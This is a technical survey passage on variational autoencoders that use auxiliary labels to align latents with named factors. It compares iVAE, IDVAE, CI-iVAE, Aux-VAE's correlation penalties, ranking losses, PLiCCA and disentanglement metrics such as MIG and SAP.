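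$$q(z|x) = \int q(z|x,u)\,p(u|x)\,du$$

Kim and colleagues follow earlier work by Zhou and Wei and build the encoder from two factors, $q(z|x,u) \propto q(z|x)\,p(z|u)$. When both factors are Gaussian, multiplying them is the usual rule for combining two measurements. If the image factor has mean 0.6 and the label factor has mean 0.7, each with variance 0.01, the result has mean 0.65 and variance 0.005. For an unlabelled image, the encoder is $q(z|x)$ alone.

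Generating images is simpler. In both designs, the user picks a value of $u$, draws a code from $p(z|u)$ and decodes it, without using the encoder.

### IDVAE's two linked VAEs

In an iVAE, the network behind the prior learns only through the image model's objective, and nothing requires it to preserve what is in the labels. Mita and colleagues add that requirement. Their Identifiable Double VAE, or IDVAE, starts from the joint probability of image and label, $\log p(x,u) = \log p(x|u) + \log p(u)$. The conditional ELBO bounds the first part. For the second part, they train another, smaller VAE on the labels alone, with encoder $q_\psi(z|u)$ and its own decoder:

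$$\log p(u) \geq \mathbb{E}_{q_\psi(z|u)}[\log p(u|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi(z|u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I))$$

*An Identifiable Double VAE For Disentangled Representations* uses the label encoder $q_\psi(z|u)$ as the prior $p(z|u)$ of the image VAE. The first term in the label VAE's bound keeps enough information in the prior to rebuild the labels, while the second discourages it from keeping more. In the 2021 conference version, training alternates between updating the label VAE and using the resulting prior to update the image VAE.

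Mita and colleagues compared β-VAE, iVAE, IDVAE and what they call FullVAE, a β-VAE with a supervised loss that matches latents directly to factors. They used dSprites, Cars3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB, a set of 24,300 photographs of toys that vary in category, elevation, rotation and lighting. Each model had as many latents as the dataset has factors, and the three supervised methods received all the factors as labels. For every method and dataset, they trained 60 models for 300,000 steps each, using six penalty strengths from 1 to 16 with ten random seeds per strength.

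IDVAE scored best on most disentanglement measures, but FullVAE did slightly better on one measure on SmallNORB, though the ranges of most methods overlapped there. β-VAE, which uses no labels, came surprisingly close to FullVAE. iVAE was less consistent, and its scores on dSprites and SmallNORB fell as the penalty grew, until it did worse than β-VAE on one measure. IDVAE didn't separate every factor. In the dSprites model whose traversals the paper shows, separate latents controlled scale and the two positions, and a fourth captured orientation reasonably well, but the fifth did not capture shape.

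In the fully labelled runs, the encoders of iVAE and IDVAE received every true factor as an input, so a high ranking could come partly from copying labels rather than inferring the factors from the images. The runs with few labels are a better test. In those runs, Mita and colleagues labelled only 1% or 10% of the training images, handled the rest as Kingma, Mohamed and colleagues did, and used a convolutional network's estimate of $u$ at test time. With 1% of the labels, IDVAE still beat β-VAE and did about as well as the fully supervised FullVAE. For Cars3D, 1% is about 176 images, fewer than the 183 car models in the set.

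IDVAE's prior preserves more information from the labels, but IDVAE doesn't assign factors to latents. The label VAE also has a standard Gaussian prior, so it has the same rotation problem, limited only by the encoder's tendency to produce uncorrelated coordinates. Its latents also come in no particular order. In the galaxy IDVAE that Ganguli and colleagues trained, radius and the two shears matched the fifth, second and eighth latents, respectively.

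### When an iVAE ignores the image

Giving the label to the encoder allows it to close the gap in the ELBO, but also opens a shortcut. The divergence term is zero if

$$q(z|x,u) = p(z|u)$$

for every training pair. An encoder that has $u$ as an input can achieve this by computing the prior and ignoring the image. Kim and colleagues call this the posterior collapse of iVAE, after a well-known failure of ordinary VAEs in which the encoder returns the standard Gaussian prior for every image.

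Collapse is harder to notice in an iVAE than in an ordinary VAE, where the collapsed latents look the same for every image. In a collapsed iVAE the latents still vary with the labels, and a plot of one against the other can show a strong match, because the encoder has copied the labels from its input. If the labels cover every factor, even the reconstructions can be good, since the decoder can draw the right galaxy from the copied radius, flux, shear and psf. The failure shows up when the labels are missing, or when the image contains something they don't describe.

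Kim and colleagues prove that training can favor this outcome. Their result applies to any iVAE whose reconstruction error satisfies a smoothness condition and grows as the latents become more uncertain. If the images are noisy enough, some collapsed model achieves a better value of the objective than that iVAE. With Gaussian noise of variance $\gamma$, the reconstruction term is the squared error divided by $2\gamma$, so noisier images reduce the weight on reconstruction error while the weight on the divergence stays the same. Raising β shifts the balance in the same direction, which may be why the iVAE's scores fell on two of Mita and colleagues' datasets.

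An image-only encoder can't take the shortcut. Kim and colleagues prove that $q(z|x)$ can't equal $p(z|u)$ for all pairs $(x, u)$ if the prior varies with $u$. The proof relies on noise that allows the same image to occur with different labels. When the image almost determines the label, the encoder can come very close to the prior, but only by recovering the label from the image, which is what alignment requires. Aux-VAE's guided latents are therefore safe from this kind of collapse. Its residual latents can still collapse in the ordinary way, and sometimes they should. Ganguli and colleagues found that, with all five galaxy factors labelled, adding noise to the residual latents had no effect on the reconstructions.

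Kim and colleagues' remedy, CI-iVAE (for "covariate-informed"), combines the two encoders in a mixture:

$$\alpha\,q(z|x) + (1-\alpha)\,q(z|x,u), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1$$

Every $\alpha$ gives a valid lower bound on $\log p_\theta(x|u)$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ recovers the iVAE, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the image-only encoder. For each training pair, the algorithm finds the $\alpha$ that gives the highest bound and updates the networks using that bound. Since $\alpha = 0$ is always available, this bound is never looser than the iVAE's, and it can still reach $\log p_\theta(x|u)$. Computing it takes roughly twice as long.

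To see why this helps, suppose the label-reading encoder has collapsed completely. Differentiating the bound at $\alpha = 0$ gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{ELBO}}{d\alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha=0} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p_\theta(x|z)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(z|u)}[\log p_\theta(x|z)]$$

The best $\alpha$ is therefore above zero whenever codes from the image-only encoder rebuild the image better than codes drawn from the prior. Training then has a reason to use the image again. If the image-only encoder is no better than the prior, $\alpha$ stays at zero and collapse remains possible. (Kim and colleagues' guarantee against collapse likewise applies only where the best $\alpha$ is positive.)

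They first tested the remedy on simulated data with known latents, repeating each experiment 20 times. The latents formed a sine curve, a quadratic curve or two circles, depending on $u$. The coefficient of determination between the true latents and those from the full encoder (1 is perfect) rose from 0.28 for iVAE to 0.92 for CI-iVAE on the two circles, from 0.52 to 0.92 on the quadratic curve, and from 0.93 to 0.98 on the sine curve. The severity of the problem therefore depends a lot on the data. On the two circles, iVAE's image-only factor $q(z|x)$ scored 0.78, far above its full encoder, so the images contained information about the latents that was lost when this factor was multiplied by the prior.

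Kim and colleagues measured how tightly image-only codes cluster by class on two sets of small images, EMNIST (handwritten characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The share of variance within classes fell from 0.55 to 0.41 on EMNIST and from 0.62 to 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST. This is weaker evidence against collapse, because the share falls when codes group by label and doesn't measure whether they preserve differences within a class.

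Kim and colleagues' most convincing test used brain scans from Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development, a large American study of children. The auxiliary variables were age, sex, stage of puberty and a score from a behavior checklist. After training, they encoded held-out scans without labels, then trained standard predictors to recover the four variables from the codes.

| Input to the predictor | Age (squared error) | Sex (error rate) | Puberty (F1 score, higher is better) | Behavior (squared error) |
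|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan measurements | 0.165 | 0.105 | 0.531 | 0.072 |
| Plain autoencoder codes | 0.336 | 0.368 | 0.188 | 0.135 |
| iVAE codes | 0.361 | 0.479 | 0.046 | 0.148 |
| CI-iVAE codes | 0.153 | 0.086 | 0.563 | 0.073 |

The iVAE was trained with all four variables, yet its codes predicted them worse than the codes of an autoencoder trained without them. Its error rate for sex was close to that of guessing. CI-iVAE codes predicted the variables about as well as the original measurements did, or slightly better, which shows that the image-only encoder had learned to extract the labelled information from scans. But the predictors could combine all the latents, so the test doesn't show that any single latent tracks age or sex.

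### The same prior with a stronger decoder

Ganguli, Kéruzoré and colleagues apply the Aux-VAE prior to simulated maps of dark matter halos, the clumps of invisible matter in which galaxies form. Each map has 64 by 64 pixels and shows the pressure of the hot gas in a halo. The auxiliary variables are the halo's mass and its concentration, meaning how much of its matter lies near the centre. They train the model on 10,142 maps. Only two of its 256 latents are guided.

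VAE decoders tend to blur fine detail, so the halo model replaces the decoder with flow matching. A network takes the code $z$ as an extra input and learns a velocity field that gradually turns random noise into a realistic image. The flow-matching loss replaces the reconstruction term, so the objective is no longer strictly an ELBO, but the divergence from $p(z|u)$ is unchanged.

The guided latents followed mass and concentration almost one to one, and image quality suffered little. Compared with a flow-matching model without latents, the new model did slightly better on one measure of distance from the training maps (83.1 against 84.1, where lower is better) and somewhat worse on another (4,819 against 4,564). The residual latents captured differences between halos that mass and concentration do not. With mass and concentration fixed at low values, codes near the centre of the residual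 distribution produced smooth halos with a single peak, while codes from its tails produced halos with several peaks, which suggests mergers in progress.

The prior's contribution to this alignment is hard to determine. In the halo model, the divergence has a weight of 0.00008, while the penalty that encourages correlation between each guided latent and its label has a weight of 0.08, a thousand times larger. For the galaxies, the divergence had the larger weight, 5 against 1. Ganguli, Kéruzoré and colleagues report no run with either term removed, but with these weights the correlation penalty probably produces most of the alignment in the halo model.

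## Penalties that tie each latent to one variable

For each galaxy, the divergence from the conditional prior pulls the guided latents towards that galaxy's labels and the residual latents towards zero. But whether a residual latent carries information about radius depends on how it varies across the whole dataset, which the aggregate posterior describes. Aux-VAE therefore adds penalties computed over many images at once.

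### Why a good ELBO may not be enough

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, explain how a trained VAE can end up with an aggregate posterior $q(z)$ unlike its prior. Let $p_\theta(z)$ be the average of the model's true posteriors over the real data. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p_\theta(z)) \leq \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x))\right]$$

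The right-hand side is the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability of the data, so reducing it to zero makes $q(z)$ match $p_\theta(z)$. However, $q(z)$ may still differ from the prior for two reasons. Training may stop at a local optimum where the gap is not zero, and $p_\theta(z)$ itself may differ from the prior, because the two are sure to match only if the model reproduces the distribution of real images.

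Their model, DIP-VAE, adds a penalty on the distance between $q(z)$ and the prior. The KL divergence between these two has no closed form, so they match covariances instead. For an encoder with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z] = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}[\Sigma(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}_{p(x)}[\mu(x)]$$

A standard encoder's $\Sigma$ has no off-diagonal entries, so any covariance between two latents comes from the means, and one version of DIP-VAE penalizes only the covariance of the means. A second term holds each latent's variance near 1, since otherwise the network could reduce the covariances by shrinking the latents. But when there are more latents than factors, keeping every latent active can split a factor across several of them.

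DIP-VAE uses no labels, so it can't determine the orientation of the latent axes. Latents that are uncorrelated and all have variance 1 keep both properties under any rotation. Aux-VAE adopts DIP-VAE's idea of penalizing the encoder's means but compares them with the labels. It uses correlations instead of covariances, so shrinking a latent doesn't reduce the penalty.

The need for a penalty in addition to the divergence is clearest for the residual latents. Their prior is the same for every galaxy, so the divergence penalizes information about the image regardless of what that information describes. It penalizes a second copy of the radius as much as an equal amount of information about flux. Perfect training would probably remove the copy because it is redundant, but no term in the ELBO targets it specifically.

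### The Aux-VAE loss

Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathrm{ELBO}_\beta + \lambda_1 \sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big[\mathrm{Align}(u_j, \mu_j) + \mathrm{Decorr}(u_j, \mu_{aux,-j})\Big] + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{Decorr}(u, \mu_{rec})$$

$\mathrm{ELBO}_\beta$ is the ELBO with the conditional prior and the divergence term multiplied by β. $\mu_j$ is the encoder's mean for guided latent $j$, $\mu_{aux,-j}$ contains the means of the other guided latents, and $\mu_{rec}$ contains those of the residual latents. The three penalties correspond to explicitness, intra-independence and inter-independence. For a galaxy model with radius and shear labels, the first rewards a strong correlation between radius and the radius latent, the second discourages correlation between radius and the shear latents, and the third discourages correlation between any label and any residual latent. No term restricts how the residual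 latents relate to one another.

Ganguli and Constantinescu published this version in 2026. The formula that Ganguli and colleagues printed in 2025 adds the penalties to the ELBO, which is a sign error because training maximizes the ELBO and minimizes the penalties. The formula also omits β, although they tuned β in their experiments.

An ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so both papers also correlate powers of the variables, up to a chosen degree $K$. With $m_v$ variables in $v$ and $m_w$ in $w$, the 2026 decorrelation penalty is

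$$\mathrm{Decorr}(v,w) = \frac{1}{K^2 m_v m_w}\sum_{k,k'=1}^{K}\sum_{i,j}\left|\mathrm{Corr}(v_i^k, w_j^{k'})\right|$$

With $K = 2$, each pair of variables contributes four correlations: between the variables themselves, between each variable and the other's square, and between the two squares. The result lies between 0 and 1 for any $K$. The 2025 version divides by $K$ instead of $K^2$, so its upper limit grows with $K$, and the same $\lambda$ gives a stronger penalty at higher $K$.

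Averaging over pairs also makes the penalty weak in models with many latents. The halo model of Ganguli and colleagues has two labels and 254 residual latents, which makes 508 pairs. If one residual latent were an exact copy of the halo's mass and no other correlations existed, the penalty at degree 1 would be about 0.002 before multiplying by $\lambda_2$.

### Two versions of the alignment term

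For a single label and its latent, the alignment terms are

$$\text{2025:}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k,k'=1}^{K}\left(1 - \left|\mathrm{Corr}(u^k, \mu^{k'})\right|\right) \qquad\qquad \text{2026:}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 - \left|\mathrm{Corr}(u^k, \mu^k)\right|\right)$$

The 2025 version compares every power of the label with every power of the latent. A perfect latent therefore still incurs a penalty, because a variable doesn't correlate perfectly with its own square. If $u$ is uniform on [0, 1], the covariance of $u$ and $u^2$ is 1/12, their variances are 1/12 and 4/45, and their correlation is 0.968. The 2026 version compares only equal powers. This table gives both penalties for a uniform label and $K = 2$:

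| Encoder mean | 2025 penalty | 2026 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.032 | 0 |
| $-u$ | 0.032 | 0 |
| $u + 0.5$ | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| $u - 0.5$ | 0.89 | 0.375 |
| $u^3$ | 0.21 | 0.094 |

The 2025 penalty is lower for $u + 0.5$ than for $u$, so it pulls the latent slightly away from the exact match that explicitness requires. A constant penalty would be harmless because it wouldn't change which latent is best. In the galaxy model, the prior easily outweighs the pull. Its variance is 1/64, so a shift of 0.5 adds 8 nats to the divergence.

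Ganguli and Constantinescu changed the formula so that perfect linear alignment, in either direction, would have no penalty. This works if the encoder has rescaled or reversed the label, but not if it has shifted it, because a shift changes how the latent's square correlates with other variables. If the latent is $u - 0.5$, its square is high for both the smallest and the largest galaxies, and it correlates with $u^2$ at only 0.25. Under either formula, this latent incurs a larger penalty than the cube, although it is linear in radius. The alignment penalty therefore works as intended only with a prior that fixes where zero lies. It would conflict with a standard Gaussian prior, which centres the latents on zero, unless the modeller also centred the labels.

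### Means, samples and minibatches

Both versions use the encoder's means, while the decoder receives sampled codes. At degree 1, sampling noise leaves the covariance with a label unchanged but increases the latent's variance, which lowers the correlation. If a guided latent's mean equals the radius exactly and its noise has variance 1/64, the correlation is 1 for the means and 0.92 for the samples. Ganguli and colleagues found that penalizing the means took much less computation than penalizing the sampled codes and gave similar accuracy, though they think more complex data may need the sampled version.

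At higher degrees the means leave something out. The 2025 derivation replaces the average of $z^k$ for an image with $\mu^k$, but for $k = 2$ the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[z^2\,|\,x] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

Suppose a residual latent's mean were independent of radius, but the encoder gave the latent more noise for larger galaxies. Its sampled values would then contain some information about radius, but the penalty would still be zero.

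Training estimates the correlations from a minibatch, the group of images it processes at one step. Ganguli and Constantinescu prove that, for a fixed encoder, the estimated penalties approach the true ones as the batch size $n$ grows, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This requires finite moments up to order $4K$ and variables that are not constant. Because the encoder changes throughout training, they present the result as a justification for the estimates, not a proof that training converges.

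In a batch of 64 galaxies, two independent variables usually appear slightly correlated by chance, with an absolute sample correlation that averages about 0.10. Because the penalty adds up absolute values, these chance correlations don't cancel, and even a perfectly disentangled encoder has a decorrelation penalty of about 0.10. Each training step therefore nudges the encoder to reduce correlations that arose by chance in that batch. Kumar and colleagues tried averaging over batches with a running estimate for their covariance penalty, but saw no significant gain.

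### How much the weights matter

The weights trade alignment against reconstruction, and Ganguli and colleagues chose them separately for each dataset:

| Dataset | β | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cars3D | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| dSprites | 10 | 2 | 2 |

For the galaxies, they tried 27 combinations of $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and β, and recorded the reconstruction error and a score, at most 1, for how much each label's correlations concentrate on one latent. The penalty weights seemed to make little difference over this range. Raising $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1 to 2 gave average scores of 0.85, 0.87 and 0.86, and the same values of $\lambda_2$ gave 0.87, 0.85 and 0.85. Raising β from 5 to 10 to 20 had a slightly larger effect, with averages of 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, but nearly doubled the reconstruction error. No run switched a penalty off, so the grid can't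 show how much the penalties contribute in total. The results are consistent with the conditional prior doing most of the aligning in the galaxy model, in contrast to the halo model.

The chosen galaxy setting also wasn't the best in the grid. Ganguli and colleagues standardized the reconstruction error and one minus the score, multiplied them and picked the setting with the smallest product. But their table gives the standardized values without signs, so a small product marks a setting close to average rather than a good one. The chosen setting had an error of 0.000018 and a score of 0.88. The setting with β at 20 and both penalty weights at 0.1 did better on both, with 0.000008 and 0.92, yet it had the largest product of all 27. The published galaxy results may therefore understate what Aux-VAE can do, though neighbouring settings differ erratically, so some of these gaps may be luck.

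### What zero correlation guarantees

Suppose training reduces a decorrelation penalty all the way to zero. How much could a residual latent still reveal about the labels?

Higher powers do help the penalty detect some nonlinear dependence. If $u$ is uniform on [0, 1], the latent $w = (u - 1/2)^2$ is determined by $u$ but uncorrelated with it, because $w$ takes the same values on both sides of the midpoint. At degree 2, the correlation between $u^2$ and $w$ is 0.25, so the penalty is no longer zero, but it is still small, about 0.12. If the labels ran from −1/2 to 1/2 instead, the square of the label would equal $w$ and the correlation would be 1. Centring the labels before taking powers would therefore make the decorrelation penalty much more sensitive to this kind of leak.

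Ganguli and Constantinescu state when checking every power would be enough. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two single variables for which $\mathbb{E}[e^{sX+tY}]$ is finite for all $s$ and $t$ close to zero. Then $X$ and $Y$ are independent if and only if

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X^k, Y^{k'}) = 0 \quad \text{for all } k, k' \geq 0$$

The proof expands the exponential as a power series whose terms contain the averages $\mathbb{E}[X^kY^{k'}]$. If every covariance is zero, each average equals $\mathbb{E}[X^k]\,\mathbb{E}[Y^{k'}]$, so the whole function factors into a part for $X$ and a part for $Y$. This function determines the joint distribution, so the variables are independent. The finiteness condition excludes variables with very heavy tails but always holds for bounded ones, such as labels scaled to [0, 1] and the encoder's means on a finite set of images.

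In practice $K$ must be finite, and then the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a latent could equal −1 for the smallest galaxies and switch sign as the scaled radius passes 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. Radius determines this latent completely, but the latent has zero covariance with both the radius and its square. The latent's own square is always 1, so that square has zero covariance with every power of the radius. The latent does correlate with the cube of the radius, but only at 0.055. A real encoder is unlikely to learn such an odd function, so this limit probably matters less than the next one. Raising $K$ also brings diminishing returns, because successive powers of a variable on [0, 1] are highly correlated (0.986 for $u^2$ and $u^3$).

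The more serious limit is that the penalty compares one label with one latent at a time. The residual latent described earlier, which records only whether the two shears have the same sign, is independent of each shear individually. It therefore doesn't correlate with any power of either shear, so it is not penalized however high $K$ is.

Detecting it would require mixed terms, such as the product of the two shears, which the penalty leaves out. Adding them is feasible for a few labels. Five labels have 10 separate powers up to degree 2, or 20 terms with the mixed products included. Up to degree 3, the count rises from 15 to 55 with mixed products. Ganguli and Constantinescu describe the current penalty as a practical proxy for reducing leakage, and the 2025 paper lists replacing polynomial correlations with measures based on mutual information as future work.

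### Matching values or matching order

A simpler way to align a latent is to train the encoder to predict the label. For a numerical label, this usually means adding the squared error $(\mu_j - u_j)^2$ to the loss. Unlike a correlation penalty, this term fixes the latent's scale and origin, and it can be computed from a single image. Aux-VAE already has this term in effect, because its conditional prior penalizes the squared distance between the latent and the label.

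Squared error requires a particular numerical scale, which isn't always meaningful. Pati and Lerch (2020), in *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders*, require only that the latent put the data in the right order. For every pair of items $a$ and $b$ in a minibatch, their loss compares the difference between the latents with the sign of the difference between the labels, then averages over the pairs:

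$$\mathcal{L}_{attr} = \mathrm{mean}_{a,b}\left|\tanh\big(\delta(z_a - z_b)\big) - \mathrm{sgn}(u_a - u_b)\right|$$

Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1 and, unlike the sign function, has a useful gradient. If galaxy $a$ is larger than galaxy $b$ and $\delta = 1$, the loss for the pair is 0.54 when $a$'s latent is 0.5 higher than $b$'s, and 1.46 when it is 0.5 lower. A correctly ordered pair can still reduce its loss by moving further apart, so $\delta$ controls how widely the latents spread. With $\delta = 10$, a correct gap of 0.5 brings the loss close to zero. A second weight, $\gamma$, multiplies the whole term, and the prior remains a standard Gaussian.

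A latent that encodes the cube of the radius satisfies this loss as well as one that encodes the radius itself. Unlike Aux-VAE's penalties, the loss requires the latent to increase with the label. But it has no decorrelation term, so other latents can still contain copies of the factor.

Pati and Lerch compared the method with β-VAE on dSprites, on handwritten digits with measured properties such as thickness and slant, and on two collections of melodies, training ten models for each method and dataset. With their method, single latents were much better at predicting an attribute and matching its rank order. The gain was smaller on a measure of how much more information the best latent carries about an attribute than the second best does. Pati and Lerch say this is because other latents also encoded the attribute. β-VAE uses no labels, so the comparison shows that labels help, but not that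 ranking is the best way to use them.

Raising a latent didn't reliably raise its attribute in two cases, the length of the handwritten digits and the rhythmic complexity of the folk melodies. Rhythmic complexity may have failed because it has a correlation of 0.89 with another attribute, note density. A single latent predicted rhythmic complexity with a score of 0.83, compared with about 0.99 for the other attributes. Pati and Lerch suggest training separate models to control correlated attributes individually. Their loss also doesn't suit binary labels, probably because any two items with the same label have a target difference of zero, which pushes each class towards a single latent value. *Attri-VAE* (2022) applies the same loss to medical images.

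### When the decoder ignores the latent

All the penalties so far act on the encoder. Gordon Rodríguez, in *On Disentanglement and Mutual Information in Semi-Supervised Variational Auto-Encoders*, shows that with such penalties the network can learn to predict the label from the image and, separately, to reconstruct the image from the unlabelled latents. The label's latent is then accurate, but changing it has no effect on the output.

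The experiments used about 1,700 photographs of 38 faces under 45 lighting conditions, and 15% of the images had labels. The model had one latent for identity, one for the angle of the light and 20 unlabelled latents. In the baseline model, varying the lighting latent did not change the lighting properly.

Gordon Rodríguez tried two remedies. The first reduced the number of unlabelled latents to two, so that the decoder had to use the labelled ones. The second added a penalty based on the mutual information between the labelled latents $y$ and the images that the decoder generates, $I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y|x)$. The second entropy is intractable, but the encoder provides a bound:

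$$-H(y|x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x,y)}\left[\log q_\phi(y|x)\right]$$

The program estimates the bound by drawing latents from the prior, decoding them into an image, encoding that image and checking whether the encoder recovers the original $y$. The encoder cannot recover $y$ if the decoder ignores it. In this table, γ is the weight on the mutual-information term. Gordon Rodríguez applied this term only to lighting. The ranges are two standard errors over 16 runs.

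| Model | Error in predicted lighting | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 20 unlabelled latents | 17.6% ± 1.8 | 0.70% ± 0.03 |
| 2 unlabelled latents | 11.9% ± 8.7 | 1.05% ± 0.29 |
| γ = 0.1 | 8.3% ± 1.1 | 0.79% ± 0.05 |
| γ = 10 | 7.5% ± 1.9 | 5.82% ± 0.58 |
| Labels for every image | 3.1% ± 3.8 | 0.59% ± 0.03 |

The mutual-information term roughly halved the error in predicted lighting but only slightly improved control over the lighting in generated images. Cutting the unlabelled latents to two gave control comparable to the fully labelled model's, but predicted lighting less accurately than using the mutual-information term did.

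Aux-VAE's penalty on the residual latents is a milder way to limit this problem. If the residual latents contain no information about radius, the decoder has to get the radius from the guided latent or draw the wrong size. The constraint is indirect, and the decoder can still use any information that the pairwise penalty misses.

An earlier method, *GLSR-VAE* (2017), constrains the decoder directly by making small changes in a latent proportional to changes in the attribute of the decoded output. This requires a differentiable formula for the attribute, which a simulator's list of galaxy radii doesn't supply. The ranking loss and the Aux-VAE penalties can use that list as it is.

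### Combinations of many variables

Pairing each auxiliary variable with its own latent is reasonable when there are five variables. A brain-imaging study may have 150, many of them overlapping measurements of the same trait, and one guided latent for each would be too many. In *A Correlation Analysis Approach to Finding Interpretable Latent Representations*, Buenfil and Lila (2026) instead pair each latent with a weighted combination of a few auxiliary variables. They call the method partially linear invertible canonical correlation analysis (PLiCCA).

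Canonical correlation analysis is a classical method for two sets of measurements on the same subjects. It finds a combination of each set so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The partially linear form in *Nonparametric Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2015) keeps one side linear and allows any function on the other. Buenfil and Lila add the requirement that a decoder can approximately rebuild the image from the latents. If $g_i(x)$ is latent $i$ and $\theta_i$ contains the weights on the auxiliary variables, PLiCCA maximizes

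$$\sum_i \left(\mathbb{E}\left[g_i(x)\,\theta_i^\top u\right]\right)^2$$

The latents must be uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1, and so must the combinations $\theta_i^\top u$. All variables have mean zero, so each expectation is a correlation.

Enforcing these constraints during training would be expensive. Buenfil and Lila prove that the problem is equivalent to a regression of $g(x)$ on the auxiliary variables, followed by a matrix calculation, provided that the latents keep enough variance. They then approximate the regression with a VAE. With encoder mean $g$, decoder $f$, standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and a matrix of weights $B$, training minimizes

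$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - B^\top u\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - f(g(x) + \epsilon)\|^2$$

The first term is, up to a constant factor, the divergence from a conditional prior with mean $B^\top u$ and variance 1. Aux-VAE fixes each guided latent's prior mean at that latent's own label, while PLiCCA learns the mean. The first term alone would be zero if $g$ and $B$ were both zero, but the noise prevents this collapse because the decoder can't use a latent whose variation is much smaller than the noise. Buenfil and Lila prove that better reconstruction requires the latents to have more total variance.

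A further penalty removes unhelpful auxiliary variables by summing the lengths of the rows of $B$, one row per variable. This drives entire rows to zero, which drops those variables from every latent. The rotation problem remains during training, because $B$ can rotate along with the latents. The final matrix calculation resolves it by choosing axes that order the latents by the strength of their correlation with the auxiliary variables, strongest first. If two of these correlations are equal, the axes for those two latents remain arbitrary.

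Buenfil and Lila tested PLiCCA on images of rings, with 300 training images and 30 auxiliary variables. Only two of the variables carried information. One had a correlation of 0.9 with the ring's contrast, and the other had a correlation of 0.7 with its ellipticity. Over 20 simulated datasets, the first two correlations on new images added up to 0.96 on average for the VAE version. The best competing method reached 0.68 and couldn't reconstruct images. The true correlations add up to 1.6, so PLiCCA recovered about 60% of the total on a task made hard by the small training set and the 28 irrelevant variables.

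They also applied PLiCCA to brain scans of 700 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study, with 150 demographic, psychological and behavioral variables. The first latent corresponded to a combination of variables, with some of the largest weights on processing speed, card sorting, alcohol consumption and sedative use. This combination resembles a pattern, running from favorable to unfavorable traits, that earlier research had found in the same project. The latent has a readable description, but it isn't aligned with a named factor in the way Aux-VAE requires. PLiCCA produces that kind of alignment only when a combination reduces to a single variable, as the true combinations did for the rings.

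## How alignment is measured

Low penalties during training don't guarantee that the latents track their factors in new images, so a trained model needs a separate test. Most tests start from a table with one row for each factor and one column for each latent. Each entry measures how strongly a latent depends on a factor, and a formula condenses the table into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Nearly all of these formulas ignore the order of the latents, which suits unsupervised models because their latents aren't assigned to factors in advance. But most scores wouldn't change if the first two latents swapped places, even though an astronomer who reads the first one as a galaxy's radius would get its flux instead.

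In the formulas below, $s_j$ is the true value of factor $j$, and $z_l$ is the encoder's mean for latent $l$. The test covers $d$ factors, and the model has $d_z$ latents.

### The gap between the two best latents

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ be the latents with the highest and second-highest mutual information with it. Then

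$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{I(s_j; z_{(1)}) - I(s_j; z_{(2)})}{H(s_j)}$$

The entropy $H(s_j)$ is the most information any latent could carry about a discrete factor, so each term lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest mutual information to penalize two faults, which makes MIG a measure of compactness. In a rotated code, several latents share the information about a factor, so the gap is small. If two latents each encode the factor exactly, the gap is zero.

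Mutual information is the same whether a latent equals the radius or the cube of the radius, but its estimate can differ. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* encodes 10,000 images and sorts each latent's values into 20 bins. If the bins have equal width, the radius is evenly spread, and the latent equals its cube, then every galaxy in the lowest 37% of the radius range goes into the first bin. The MIG term for radius then falls from 1 to about 0.64.

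Separated attribute predictability (SAP), which Kumar and colleagues proposed along with DIP-VAE, uses the same kind of gap but measures dependence by linear prediction. For continuous factors, *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) writes it in terms of squared correlations:

$$\mathrm{SAP} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big[\mathrm{Corr}(s_j, z_{(1)})^2 - \mathrm{Corr}(s_j, z_{(2)})^2\Big]$$

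Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two latents with the highest squared correlations. Because SAP measures only linear relationships, it can be too low or too high. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) showed both errors with artificial codes. In the first code, each latent was the fifteenth power of its own factor, and SAP was only 0.32 although each latent determined its factor exactly. The second code added a third latent, $s_1^{25} + s_2^{25}$, which mixes both factors, to a perfect pair. The paper reports a SAP score of 0.98 for this code. The exact correlations give about 0.90, which is still high.

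Neither gap measures whether a latent carries more than one factor. Suppose radius and flux each take ten equally likely values, numbered 0 to 9, and a single latent equals ten times the radius number plus the flux number. That latent determines both factors. If no other latent reveals either, MIG is 1 as long as the bins are fine enough. *FAVAE* (2019) reported that training on simple data with a strong penalty gathered all the factors in one latent and raised MIG. Its experiments excluded such models.

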